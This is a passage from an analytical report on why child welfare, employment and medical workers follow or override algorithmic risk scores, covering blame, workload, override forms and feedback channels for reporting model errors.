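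The predictions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 per cent.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Swiss supervisors monitor how quickly jobseekers find work. In an earlier survey, 23 per cent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the official performance index, and another 57 per cent had no formal target but discussed such measures with their supervisors. When someone stays unemployed for a long time, the supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the person had poor prospects. A prediction seems to settle the question. If someone is still looking for work after 150 days, the caseworker appears to be at fault if the model predicted 60 days, but not if it predicted 300.

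In their model, a caseworker expects a jobseeker to need $b$ days without extra help. Effort $e$, between 0 and 1, cuts this to $b(1-e)$. The supervisor sees the prediction $p$ and expects the person to find work within $\kappa p$ days, where $\kappa$ measures how much slack the supervisor allows. When $\kappa p$ is below $b$, the least effort that avoids blame is

$$e = 1 - \frac{\kappa p}{b}$$

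If $b = 100$ and $\kappa = 1$, the caseworker puts in an effort of 0.1 when the prediction is 90 days, 0.4 when it is 60 days, and none when it is 100 days or more. The caseworker therefore works hardest for people with favourable predictions, which is the opposite of what the service wanted.

A second version of the theoretical model adds luck. In this version, effort helps most when the deadline is within reach, because a caseworker who expects to miss it anyway has little to gain by trying. The response should therefore be strongest when the predictive tool and the caseworker both forecast a short spell of unemployment. The increase in second meetings was largest in that group, at about 13 points. Among other jobseekers with short predictions from the tool, it was about 6 points when the caseworker expected more than 180 days and roughly zero when the caseworker expected between 91 and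 180. The theory implies that the increase for the 91-to-180-day group should fall between the other two, but the estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

The explanation also depends on supervisors seeing the predictions, which Arni and Körtner assume but do not show. A favourable prediction may instead have persuaded caseworkers that one more meeting would get the person into a job. The results do count against the simpler explanation that caseworkers always favour easy cases, because without a prediction they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work soon.

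### What mock jurors think

The studies of judges and caseworkers infer a fear of blame from behaviour or interviews. Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly, mostly for radiologists. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had caught the brain bleed, 72.9 per cent of participants found the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0 per cent when the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the shares were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. These figures appear in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from AZmed, which sells radiology software.

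In the experiment described in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants blamed a radiologist more for ignoring a correct AI warning than for missing the problem without AI. But when the radiologist and the AI both missed the problem, participants treated the radiologist no better than one who had used no AI.

Participants blamed radiologists less when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for overlooking a correct alarm about a brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken all-clear. The share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants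 learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. So agreeing with the tool can reduce blame, but perhaps only if people know how reliable it is.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment in which researchers randomly gave nearly 300 mock jurors one of two versions of a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion, or simply the second look.

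Blaming the tool may also fail to protect a worker, even if people agree that the tool was at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American participants divided fault for harms involving generative AI, and a third of them assigned some to the AI system. When the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the person who had used the AI.

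These findings apply only partly to caseworkers. A scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, and another expert can recheck it, whereas a risk score is only a forecast about a family. A screener is also more likely to answer to a supervisor, an inquiry or a newspaper than to a jury. The experiments also don't test how people would judge a worker who trusted a false alarm and sent an investigator to a blameless family.

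The reaction to an ignored warning seems most likely to carry over. Albright quotes a school therapist who imagined an algorithm marking someone high-risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

### Remedies and their drawbacks

An agency can promise not to discipline workers for an override merely because the case turned out badly, as long as they recorded a reason based on what they knew at the time. This reduces $O$, what the worker stands to lose from a mistaken override. For the worker with $F = 2$, $O = 10$ and $c = 1$, halving $O$ lowers the threshold for overriding from 0.92 to 0.86, so the worker is still very reluctant to disagree with the tool.

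The promise would also protect people who override badly, as most bail judges did. The agency should therefore require reasons that somebody can check, and retrain workers whose reasons are repeatedly poor. The agency also can't make promises on behalf of a court or a newspaper, and the written reason might become evidence against the worker. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about this kind of record. Another said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". An agency could therefore write reasoned overrides into its guidelines, so that a worker who makes one is following the rules.

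After a child is harmed, reviewers should judge the decision on what the worker knew when they made it, which is difficult once the outcome is known. The agency could remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with nine similar ones in which nothing went wrong, and ask several experienced screeners from another county what they would have done. The screeners should answer first without the tool's score, then again with the score and the tool's error rates. They need the error rates because mock jurors were harsher when they did not know how many alarms were false. If most of the screeners would also have closed the report, the harm alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

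This review takes staff time, and it won't work after a death that has been widely reported. The file also contains only what the worker wrote down. If all the reviewers would have made the same decision, they may share the same bad habit. The agency should use the same review when a worker followed the tool's recommendation and harm resulted.

A second signature spreads the blame, but a supervisor who expects to share responsibility for a child's injury may refuse more overrides, so workers will propose fewer. People can also seek a second signature only to protect themselves. Two of the ten physicians described consulting other specialists before prescribing as a way to limit legal risk. The second person's opinion would be more useful if they gave it before learning the first person's view, though this would take longer.

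Another option is to show the score without a recommendation. Caseworkers would then have no recommendation to override, but the Fribourg experiment suggests that they can still be judged against the prediction alone. If Arni and Körtner are right, hiding the predictions from whoever appraises caseworkers would remove that pressure, but a caseworker with unusually hard cases would lose a good defence. Removing a recommendation can also take away the protection from blame that staff relied on to make decisions the agency wanted. Albright cites David Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the agency removed its recommendations to release, although it changed its risk predictions at the same time.

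An agency that wants staff to close more low-risk reports could instead deliberately protect them from blame, as Kentucky did for judges. The state's legislature chose a cut-off of 14 rather than deriving one from the scores, and this was much more lenient than the cut-off of 4 that would have matched what judges were already doing. A county director could likewise sign a policy that makes closing low-risk reports the default, publish how often children below the cut-off later come to harm, and publicly accept responsibility for those cases. Screeners would then have less to fear from closing a report. The policy would also protect screeners who closed reports without reading them properly, which is another reason to review decisions that agree with the tool as well as overrides.

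## Workload and the effort an override takes

Even a worker who has no targets and fears no blame needs time to disagree with a tool. A busy worker may read the score before forming any view of the case. Another may form a view but drop it because only workers who disagree with the score have to fill in a form. Workload can also encourage overrides. A decision to investigate makes work for colleagues, so a worker who wants to spare them may reject a high score.

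### Too little time to form a view

One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that they usually follow the tool more "if you're in a hurry". The supervisors and several screeners said they used the score to help with cases they were unsure about. Screeners in a hurry may rely on the score for the same reason, since a screener who has read less of a family's file will be unsure more often.

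Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of hurry on 28 pathology staff. Each participant looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI model's prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. If $I$ is a person's first estimate, $A$ the AI's prediction and $F$ the final estimate, their reliance on the AI is

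$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

Someone who first estimated 20 per cent, saw a prediction of 40 and settled on 30 has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This measure counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the prediction. But in a regression that accounted for direction, the AI's prediction also had more weight under time pressure (0.48 with the countdown, 0.41 without).

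The countdown did not make people abandon correct answers more often. A wrong prediction led someone to change a correct answer about whether tumour cells exceeded 25 per cent, the level needed for a genetic test, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, though 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference.

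Relying on the AI was also fairly sensible, since the average error under the countdown was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 points without it. With neither the AI nor the countdown, the average error was 13.6 points.

A hurried screener may miss more information than a hurried pathologist. The pathologists had the whole image in front of them, whereas a screener has to search for records and question the caller. Allegheny's screeners coped with the faulty scores partly because they could look up the correct history themselves. A screener without time to do that has much less information to check a score against. Rosbach and colleagues also caution that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases rather than from a time limit on each one.

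Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect of time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI advice more readily when they had more time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure decided faster and over-relied on AI advice more when they saw it before making their own decision than when it came in other ways. People without time pressure did not show this pattern.

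One possible explanation is that using advice can take time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a study of three radiology departments. In two of them, radiologists stopped using the AI's results altogether because reconciling them with their own was so demanding. A review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians override between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, and other research links this partly to workload. People in a hurry may therefore choose whichever response is quicker. For a high-risk referral in Allegheny, agreeing is quicker because the software has already selected "screen in".

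Extra time does not improve every decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who spent longer on a diagnosis were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right. The first pattern disappeared when the stakes were higher. The researchers did not set how long people spent on each diagnosis, so people may simply have spent longer on the cases they found hard.

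A tool can also save workers time. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that almost all of the reduction in harm to children came from complex referrals. They suggest that the score condensed a long, disorganised family history, leaving the team more attention for the rest of the case. An agency could lose that benefit if it responds to a new tool by giving each worker more cases.

### A form only for people who disagree

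Allegheny's workers found having to write a reason for an override tedious and saw no value in it, although the designers had meant it to make them reflect. Kawakami and colleagues report that, to avoid this extra work, workers may sometimes accept a high-risk default they disagree with.

The designers' idea resembles what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think before they accept advice. For example, the software might withhold its recommendation until the user has entered an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. These designs need not feel very burdensome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people doing office tasks with an AI assistant and found no significant difference in how demanding they felt,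 though the tasks differed.

In Allegheny, screeners have to explain their reasoning on a form only when they disagree with a high-risk default. The form may improve the reasoning of screeners who were going to override anyway, but it does nothing to make those who accept the default without thinking reflect, and it gives everyone a reason to agree.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a way to add friction without this bias, in which the software shows every prediction but puts a yellow flag on some to prompt extra care. The flag appears before the user decides, so the user can't avoid it by agreeing with the prediction. The paper suggests that flags could trigger biased overrides, for instance of credit decisions, and lists compulsory written reasons for overrides as one possible remedy. Requiring a form makes sense in that case because the aim is to restrain overrides.

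In the threshold formula, $c$ is the effort of overriding minus the effort of agreeing. If both require a written reason of the same length, the reason cancels out and the threshold is the same as with no form. But the paperwork would be at least double what it would be if only overrides required a reason, since most decisions are agreements.

A tedious form for screening out high-risk referrals deters screeners more on a busy day, so a family's chance of an investigation would depend partly on how many other people had phoned that afternoon. An agency that sees a missed harm as far worse than a needless investigation might want that deterrent, but it would do better to tell screeners to be surer before they screen out these referrals.

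### The work of feeding a tool

In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a child welfare agency in the American Midwest that looked after about 1,300 children. Over eight months, Saxena observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Sixteen said constraints such as high caseloads prevented them from using the agency's algorithms as intended.

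The algorithm that frustrated the caseworkers most was a scored questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. Its designers meant it to help staff discuss a child's needs. The state also used the scores to recommend a level of foster care and to set the foster parents' pay. To complete it properly, a caseworker should talk to teachers and others who know the child. Most had time to talk only to the foster parents, who were paid more when the scores showed greater needs.

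A caseworker who thought the resulting payment was too low could ask for an "exceptional rate". This official route took extra time and a supervisor's approval, so caseworkers found it easier to change the child's scores until the software produced the payment they wanted. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that this happened. Another reason was that many thought the basic payment was too low and feared that foster parents would give up the child. The changed scores left false information about the child's mental health in the records.

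Fourteen interviewees worried that colleagues would treat algorithms as a safe default, because questioning one would add to a caseworker's load. A programme director said that new recruits were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". The interviews did not measure what these colleagues did.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, extended the research to two years and 80 meetings. They argue that debates about these tools overlook the labour of collecting and entering the data. CANS has 104 items, and caseworkers repeat it for each child every six months, so a caseworker with 20 foster children would complete 40 routine assessments a year. One consultant in the earlier study said that doing an assessment properly "can take hours". If each took two hours, the 40 assessments would take 80 hours, or two working weeks, not including time to check the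 results. Only two of the 20 people interviewed for the later study were case managers, so much of its evidence about their workload comes from supervisors and other colleagues.

The agency had more success with a tool of its own, which staff used to discuss a child's trauma and track progress. It set aside meetings for these discussions and trained one person on each team to do the scoring, so that the others could concentrate on the child. Eleven of the 20 interviewees in the first study still said the tool added to an already heavy workload, but 15 found it helpful to keep working with it in meetings. The agency had to pay for that time. The meetings also brought in specialists and training, so the time alone may not explain why this tool was more successful.

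### Work for colleagues

The Allegheny supervisor who screened out a report with a score of 13 was trying to spare investigators. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff generally disregarded mid-range scores, which they found hard to interpret, so the score may have mattered little to the supervisor compared with a colleague's workload. Workload can also be a consideration when the score is higher and screening out does count as an override.

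State rules required staff at the Midwestern agency to use a checklist for signs of sex trafficking with foster children over 10, and staff had no way to hold cases back. They had to refer a child to a specialist team if the child met one of the more serious criteria or three of the milder ones, such as having unexplained money or clothes. One supervisor had to refer a 12-year-old boy even though staff had known him for years and attributed his behaviour to earlier sexual trauma. The team received a large number of cases that did not need it and, according to Saxena and Guha, no extra resources to deal with them. Children who did need the team got less of its attention.

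Limited capacity can therefore be a good reason to disagree with a tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how decision-makers respond less to recommendations once they lack the capacity to act on them, but notes that scarce resources may also make people rely too much on algorithms. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models decision-makers who respond less as the algorithm flags more cases. If a county lowers the cut-off for its high-risk default, its override rate may rise simply because investigators cannot take more cases.

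To include this in the threshold, let $w$ be the cost to the worker of making work for colleagues by following a recommendation to investigate. They bear this cost whether or not the recommendation is right, so the expected cost of following it becomes $qF + w$, and the worker overrides when

$$q > \frac{O + c - w}{F + O + v}$$

Concern for colleagues therefore offsets the effort of the form. With $F = 2$, $O = 10$, $c = 1$ and $v = 0$, the threshold is 0.92 when $w$ is 0 and 0.67 when $w$ is 3. When $w$ is 6, it falls to 0.42, and the worker overrides some recommendations that they think are probably right. An agency's override rate could look normal because the effects of a tedious form and an overstretched investigation unit happen to cancel out.

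When caseworkers override a score because they lack time or staff, the override is little evidence of whether the score was accurate. Singh and colleagues would exclude these overrides from the data used to improve a model's recommendations. They developed their framework at a health company and have not yet reported tests of its predictions. Managers still need to know about these overrides, because they show where the agency lacks investigators.

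Extra work can also affect what staff record. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which caseworkers were much less likely than clinical therapists to identify mental health needs. The therapists had better training for this and earned money by treating the needs they found. Caseworkers who found a need had to contact providers and arrange appointments.

An agency that records provisional decisions can look for these effects by comparing busy shifts with quiet ones:

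- If screeners' provisional decisions match the default more often on busy shifts, they may lack the time to form a view.
- If they start with as many disagreements but drop more of them, the form is a more likely cause.
- If they override more high-risk defaults when investigators have many open cases, they may be protecting colleagues.

The calls may also differ between shifts, so the agency should compare similar referrals and ask the screeners about some of them.

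### Nine hours a month

Suppose agreeing with a recommendation takes 2 minutes and overriding it takes 20, mostly because an override requires a written explanation. A worker with 30 doubtful cases a month would spend 1 hour agreeing with every recommendation or 10 hours overriding them all. Overriding adds 9 hours, more than a full working day, and the worker still has the same number of cases to get through.

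If those 18 extra minutes correspond to $c = 1$ for the worker with $F = 2$ and $O = 10$, $c$ rises to 2 in a week when each minute matters twice as much, and the worker stops overriding.

The agency could replace the full explanation with a short list of reasons, require it for only a random fifth of overrides, or keep requiring it for all of them and give the worker fewer cases. The table assumes that choosing from a list takes 1 minute and a full explanation takes another 17 minutes.

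| Rule | Extra time for 30 overrides | What the agency loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation every time | 9 hours | Overrides that workers drop to avoid the form |
| Short list only | 30 minutes | The facts behind each reason |
| Short list, plus a full explanation for one in five | 2 hours 12 minutes | The facts behind 24 of the 30 overrides |
| Full explanation, with time credited | 9 hours, taken off the caseload | A rough sign of how strongly the worker disagreed |

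A short list removes nearly all of the extra effort and lowers this worker's usual threshold from 0.92 to 0.84. The threshold can't go much lower without a change in what the worker stands to lose from each kind of mistake. Singh and colleagues' categories would make a reasonable start for the list: the worker knows something the system doesn't, disagrees on the same facts, lacks the time or staff, or has to follow another rule. Their fifth category is that the worker lacks the skill or confidence to do what the tool recommends, which few people would admit. Even an honest answer can have too little detail to be useful. Allegheny County would not have learned from a tick beside "Information missing from the records" that a child's father was in jail, so nobody could have corrected the input.

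Asking for a full explanation of one in five overrides, chosen at random, would recover some of those facts. The software should make the choice only after the worker has confirmed the override, so that nobody can back out to avoid writing one. Rare faults could still go unnoticed. If a bad input causes five overrides in a year, there is about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5$) that none of them gets a full explanation.

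The worker could also still be sure of avoiding the long form by agreeing with the software. To prevent this, the agency could draw the sample from all decisions. If the worker handles 100 recommendations a month and the software picks six at random, agreeing no longer lowers the chance of having to fill in the form, but on average fewer than two of the six explanations will concern the 30 doubtful cases.

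If the agency credits workers for the time they spend on overrides, it can still require an explanation for each one. A worker who spends 9 hours on overrides in a 150-hour month should get about 6 per cent fewer cases. For nine such workers, the agency would need another 81 hours of staff time a month, more than half a full-time post. If it doesn't hire anyone, colleagues will have to take the extra cases and will have less time to form their own views. When an override takes 20 unpaid minutes, a worker's willingness to make one gives some indication of how sure they are. Once the time is credited, the form should ask workers how sure they are.

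The short list with a one-in-five sample seems the best choice for most agencies, provided that they credit workers for the time the long forms take. That would come to 1 hour 42 minutes a month for this worker. An agency should first time its own forms. If an override takes 4 minutes instead of 20, the 30 cases add only 1 hour, and the form is probably not what is stopping people.

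## Building a feedback channel that workers will use

A short form and a lighter caseload make it easier for workers to report mistakes in scores, but they will stop if their reports have no effect. Allegheny County gave its screeners a way to report doubtful scores to the people who maintained the tool, and some screeners gave up reporting them.

### How workers gave up

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes a function the department added as a quality check so that workers could report scores that seemed wrong or surprising. The text box for explaining an override was partly meant for the same purpose.

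One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that they usually got no acknowledgement that anyone had read their comments. Other staff got replies but found them unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. One described the replies as "explaining to you why the score is actually right", and another said "there's no point" in giving feedback. Staff also said they had fewer critical discussions about the tool with each other than they used to. Those discussions had been another way to catch mistakes, since a colleague might recognise an odd score from an earlier case.

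These are a few people's recollections from one office, and some of the replies they resented may have been correct. Still, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) repeated the complaint in its summary of the research without disputing it. The department planned to train new staff in how the tool works and to tell screeners which kinds of override improved or weakened their decisions, but its plans did not include a promise to answer workers' reports.

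On an older web page, Allegheny County said it refined the model using "ongoing feedback from call screening staff". The county's page in October 2026 covers the tool's development and evaluation but does not mention a way for staff to report errors. The county may still have one, since a public web page might not describe internal procedures.

An agency may have no feedback channel, one that nobody answers, or one where the replies are defensive. Allegheny came close to having no channel in its early months. When Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 screeners in early 2017, all of them had seen at least one score that seemed inaccurate. Nine said they told a supervisor, and only one mentioned contacting the technology staff. Most doubts would have reached the people who could fix the model only if a supervisor passed them on.

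If nobody answers the reports sent through a feedback channel, workers may stop sending them, and managers may mistake the silence for satisfaction. An agency with no channel can at least see that it is not hearing from its workers. Defensive replies discourage reporting further because they make it unpleasant as well as useless.

The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a correct override is worth 8 to the worker with $F = 2$, $O = 10$ and $c = 1$ if somebody uses it. If the worker believes that half of correct overrides get used, $v$ is 4 and they override when they are at least 69 per cent sure. They need to be 85 per cent sure if they think one in eight gets used, and 92 per cent sure if they think none do. If they think none get used and also expect every override to bring a hostile reply as burdensome as the form, $c$ rises to 2 and they never override.

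An agency can find out which problem it has by reading the last 20 reports from workers and the replies to them. If it has no reports, it can ask workers whom they tell when a score looks wrong.

Whoever replies to a worker's feedback can disagree with it and still be useful. Suppose a screener thinks a high score came from a family's welfare benefits, which the Allegheny model stopped using in November 2018. The person replying should explain this, name the records that did raise the score, and ask whether those look right, because if they only defend the score's accuracy, the screener has nothing to check.

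### The request that succeeded

Screeners in the same agency did get some things changed. A few noticed doubtful scores when a referral contained duplicate identification numbers. Hornby Zeller Associates report that the county corrected this in November 2016, three months after the tool's launch, although its matching software still missed some duplicates in 2019.

Screeners also asked for the model to include what the caller was alleging. The first version left this out because the department thought that the model was best at judging long-term risk and that screeners could weigh the allegation separately. The department writes that it "yielded" because including the allegation increased screeners' confidence in the score.

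The version Allegheny County introduced in November 2018 has 14 yes-or-no variables for the current allegation, such as truancy, neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse. The county also dropped the model that predicted further referrals, partly because staff felt families it scored highly often didn't need an investigation.

The new version was more accurate. Given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it gave the removed child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time, up from about 70 per cent for the old version. But the county changed its statistical method and some of its data sources at the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the allegation variables contributed.

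The change left some of the screeners' complaints unresolved, because the categories are broad and repeated calls from a feuding parent can still raise the score.

The county had made the change its screeners asked for, but some staff did not know about it. About three years later, a screener told Kawakami and colleagues that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then reran a truancy referral after adding allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and saw the score go up. Two supervisors also doubted that the type of allegation made much difference. All four supervisors in the study had been in the job for at least five years, so both had been there when the county made the change.

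The request also had two advantages that a screener reporting one strange score can't count on. Screeners were asking for one general change, and the county was already rebuilding the model.

### How much to tell workers about the model

Workers write better reports if they know what goes into a score. Allegheny County told its staff little about this because it feared they would manipulate the inputs.

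Caseworkers at the Midwestern foster care agency did so, but they filled in the whole questionnaire themselves. Most of Allegheny's inputs come from stored records, and a screener mainly controls which people and types of allegation are listed on the referral. Leaving someone off the referral also makes the family's record less accurate, which may deter a conscientious screener. However, the 2018 change strengthened the case for secrecy somewhat, because it made the choice of allegation affect the score.

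The case for openness is that secrecy doesn't seem to have worked. Staff learned about the tool by rerunning it with different inputs. The county had also published the list of variables online and offered the weights on request. Anyone determined to game the model could have obtained both, so the secrecy mostly kept the information from busy screeners who never thought to look.

Some of what staff taught themselves was wrong. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance still raised scores, and a screener wondered whether dead relatives counted. Another supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between two runs with no apparent change to the inputs. The tool may have been at fault, or somebody may have updated a record between the runs. The supervisor had no way to tell which, and could have reported only that the score had dropped.

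Workers need less information to spot an error than to game a score. In the case of the jailed father, the screener needed to know that the father's records had raised the score, but not how many points each month in jail had added. An agency could show the people and records that affected a score most and hide the exact weights. One Allegheny screener asked for something like this, a list of the top three influences on a score.

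The software should show this list only after the worker has entered the allegation and recorded a provisional decision. If someone then edits the referral and the score crosses a cut-off, a reviewer can check the reason. Several Allegheny workers wanted to see how changing the inputs would affect a score, and staff could try this on a practice copy of the tool with invented families.

Some workers would still learn which allegation raises a score most and use that knowledge. If this happens often, the agency should check how hard it is to override the tool openly, since a slow official process was part of the problem at the foster care agency.

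### Following one report

Suppose a teacher tells a hotline in the invented County A that a six-year-old keeps coming to school without lunch. The screener lists both parents on the referral. The father has spent eight of the past twelve months in jail, and his older children in another household have long histories with the agency. The referral scores 19. The mother says the father has not seen the child for four years, and the school confirms it.

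This could easily happen with a model like Allegheny's. The 2018 version counts the months a parent has spent in the county jail over the past year and the past three years, but Kawakami and colleagues point out that it does not account for the parent's relationship with the child. One screener described the same difficulty with a father who had last seen his 15-year-old son when the boy was 3.

The screener proposes an override and also opens a fault report. The report should be separate from the override form, because a worker may want to report a bad score that didn't change the decision, or one they went along with. The software fills in the referral number, score and model version, and saves a copy of every input because records change from day to day. In Allegheny, analysts took a long time to investigate possible calculation errors, partly because the original system stored too few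 of the intermediate steps.

The screener writes one sentence about what looks wrong and another about how they know, then ticks a box if a decision is waiting. In this case, they would write, "Father has had no contact with the child for four years. Mother and school both say so." This should take about two minutes.

An analyst and an experienced screener then sort the report together. Neither should have built the model, since people who built it may defend it. The analyst can trace the score, and the screener can judge whether the missing fact matters.

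| Type of problem | Example | Who can act | When the worker hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | The jail record belongs to another man with the same name | Records staff correct it and the supervisor reruns the score | Same day if a decision is waiting |
| Missing context | He is the father but never sees the child | The supervisor decides the case and the model team considers a new input | Two weeks for the finding, three months for any change to the model |
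| Wrong target | A truant teenager may well enter care, but is in no danger at home | The head of the hotline, with screeners | Three months |
| Disagreement over values | Whether an old jail sentence should count against a family at all | The agency's director, after hearing from staff and families | By a published date |

The birth record shows that the man is the child's father, so listing him is not a data error. When the analyst reruns the tool without him, the score falls from 19 to 11. His records therefore account for the high score, but 11 may be too low, because he might come back into the child's life after his release. The pair classify the report as missing context. They leave him on the referral, since deleting him would make the family's record false.

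Because the family can't wait for a new model, the supervisor reads the report that afternoon, agrees that a missing lunch doesn't justify an investigation, and screens the referral out. The analyst then checks other referrals for the same problem and finds 14 from the past three months in which an absent parent's records had pushed the score over the cut-off. Supervisors look again at the three that are still open.

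The model team could add a question about when each parent last saw the child. The team would need to test whether the answer improves the predictions, and the question would give workers one more input to manipulate. Until the team decides, the head of the hotline could suspend the default for referrals where the score exceeds the cut-off only because of an absent parent. Someone on duty should always have the authority to suspend a default the same day, in case a fault affects many families at once.

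The screener hears by the next working day that a named person has the report. Within two weeks, the screener learns that the father's records had raised the score by 8 points, that supervisors are reviewing three other families, and that the model team will decide about the new question by a given date. If the team decides against it, the screener gets the reason and can ask someone outside the team to review the decision.

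The agency should also tell the rest of its staff what it changed, when and why, and which requests it turned down. It can keep this information in a log open to all staff. Supervisors can mention new entries at shift meetings, and new staff can read the log during training. Hornby Zeller Associates recommended that Allegheny document its technical fixes, though mainly to help develop the tool further. A log for screeners might also have kept one of them from believing that allegations didn't count.

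If workers send 10 reports a month, and the analyst and the screener each spend two hours on every report, sorting them takes 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of a full-time post. Fixing the problems would take more time. The foster care tool that caseworkers found most helpful also needed "significant investments from the agency leadership", according to Saxena's *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2023).

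Managers will want to know whether this money is well spent. Hornby Zeller Associates suggested a benchmark of 85 per cent of screeners reporting that they always or almost always use the tool. A better benchmark would measure the people responsible for answering workers' reports, such as whether they answer nine in ten on time. They could meet it by sending empty replies, so the agency should also ask each worker whether the answer dealt with what they had reported.

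### When the score is accurate and workers still object

Correcting records will not settle every complaint. Under the first version of the Allegheny tool, staff followed the high-risk default only about 61 per cent of the time. The department thought this was partly because many of the children were older and the allegations about them did not feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. It also had hospital data showing that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury.

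The screeners and the model may both have been right about these teenagers. The department considered pressing staff harder to agree with the tool, and it also considered directing the teenagers to more suitable services. The second option accounts for both the score and the screeners' objection, and an agency that closed each complaint with the note "score accurate" would probably never think of it.

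Workers can raise such objections before an agency builds anything. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Holten Møller and colleagues, who held design workshops with job placement caseworkers, data scientists and developers. The data scientists concentrated on predicting long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted different kinds of help. If the agency waits until the tool is running to ask caseworkers for comments, it has already paid for a prediction they didn't want. Some of Allegheny's screeners also told Hornby Zeller Associates that intake staff should have tested the tool before its launch, or at least had a say in its design.

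Caseworkers are likely to know early if a prediction won't help them make a decision. But they should not make the final decision about what a tool predicts, because they have interests of their own and the families have more at stake.

### Protecting people who report

A useful report may reveal that the worker did something wrong, such as following a score they disbelieved or skipping a step. In late 2017, Allegheny's call screening staff were short-staffed and overwhelmed by calls, and they began sorting referrals by how serious they seemed before running the tool. When they ran it on the "likely not serious" pile, sometimes a week or two later, some of the referrals scored as high-risk. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the department writes that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It does not explain the managers' silence, but they may have feared blame or been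 too busy.

Aviation has long experience of getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

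The US aviation regulator started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the body that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over handling the reports. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends alerts about hazards and publishes a newsletter of lessons from the reports.

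Pilots and other aviation staff have since sent in well over a million reports. This suggests that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body that protects them, although it doesn't show whether the neutrality or the waiver matters more. Hospital staff often say that one reason they don't use their reporting systems is that they get no response, so protection alone may not be enough to keep people reporting.

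The comparison with child welfare is weak for three reasons. Pilots have a strong personal reason to want hazards fixed because they are on the plane, whereas screeners do not suffer when a model's score for a family is wrong. Screeners may also never find out whether a score was misleading, while a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows that something went wrong. Finally, removing names works better among hundreds of thousands of pilots than in an office of nine screeners, where colleagues could immediately recognise the case of the absent father.

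A small agency should therefore promise confidentiality rather than anonymity, and back it with a written rule that managers may not use fault reports in appraisals or discipline. The rule should also cover workers who report their own shortcuts, but not those who falsify records or knowingly leave a child in danger. Like the pilots' waiver, it should apply only to people who report promptly. The analyst and screener who sort the reports should work outside the reporter's management line, and could come from a neighbouring county if the agency is very small. They need the worker's name to ask questions and reply. Managers need only the facts of the case and the proposed repair. If those facts would identify the worker, the analyst should ask the worker before passing them on.

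## Using disagreements to correct the model

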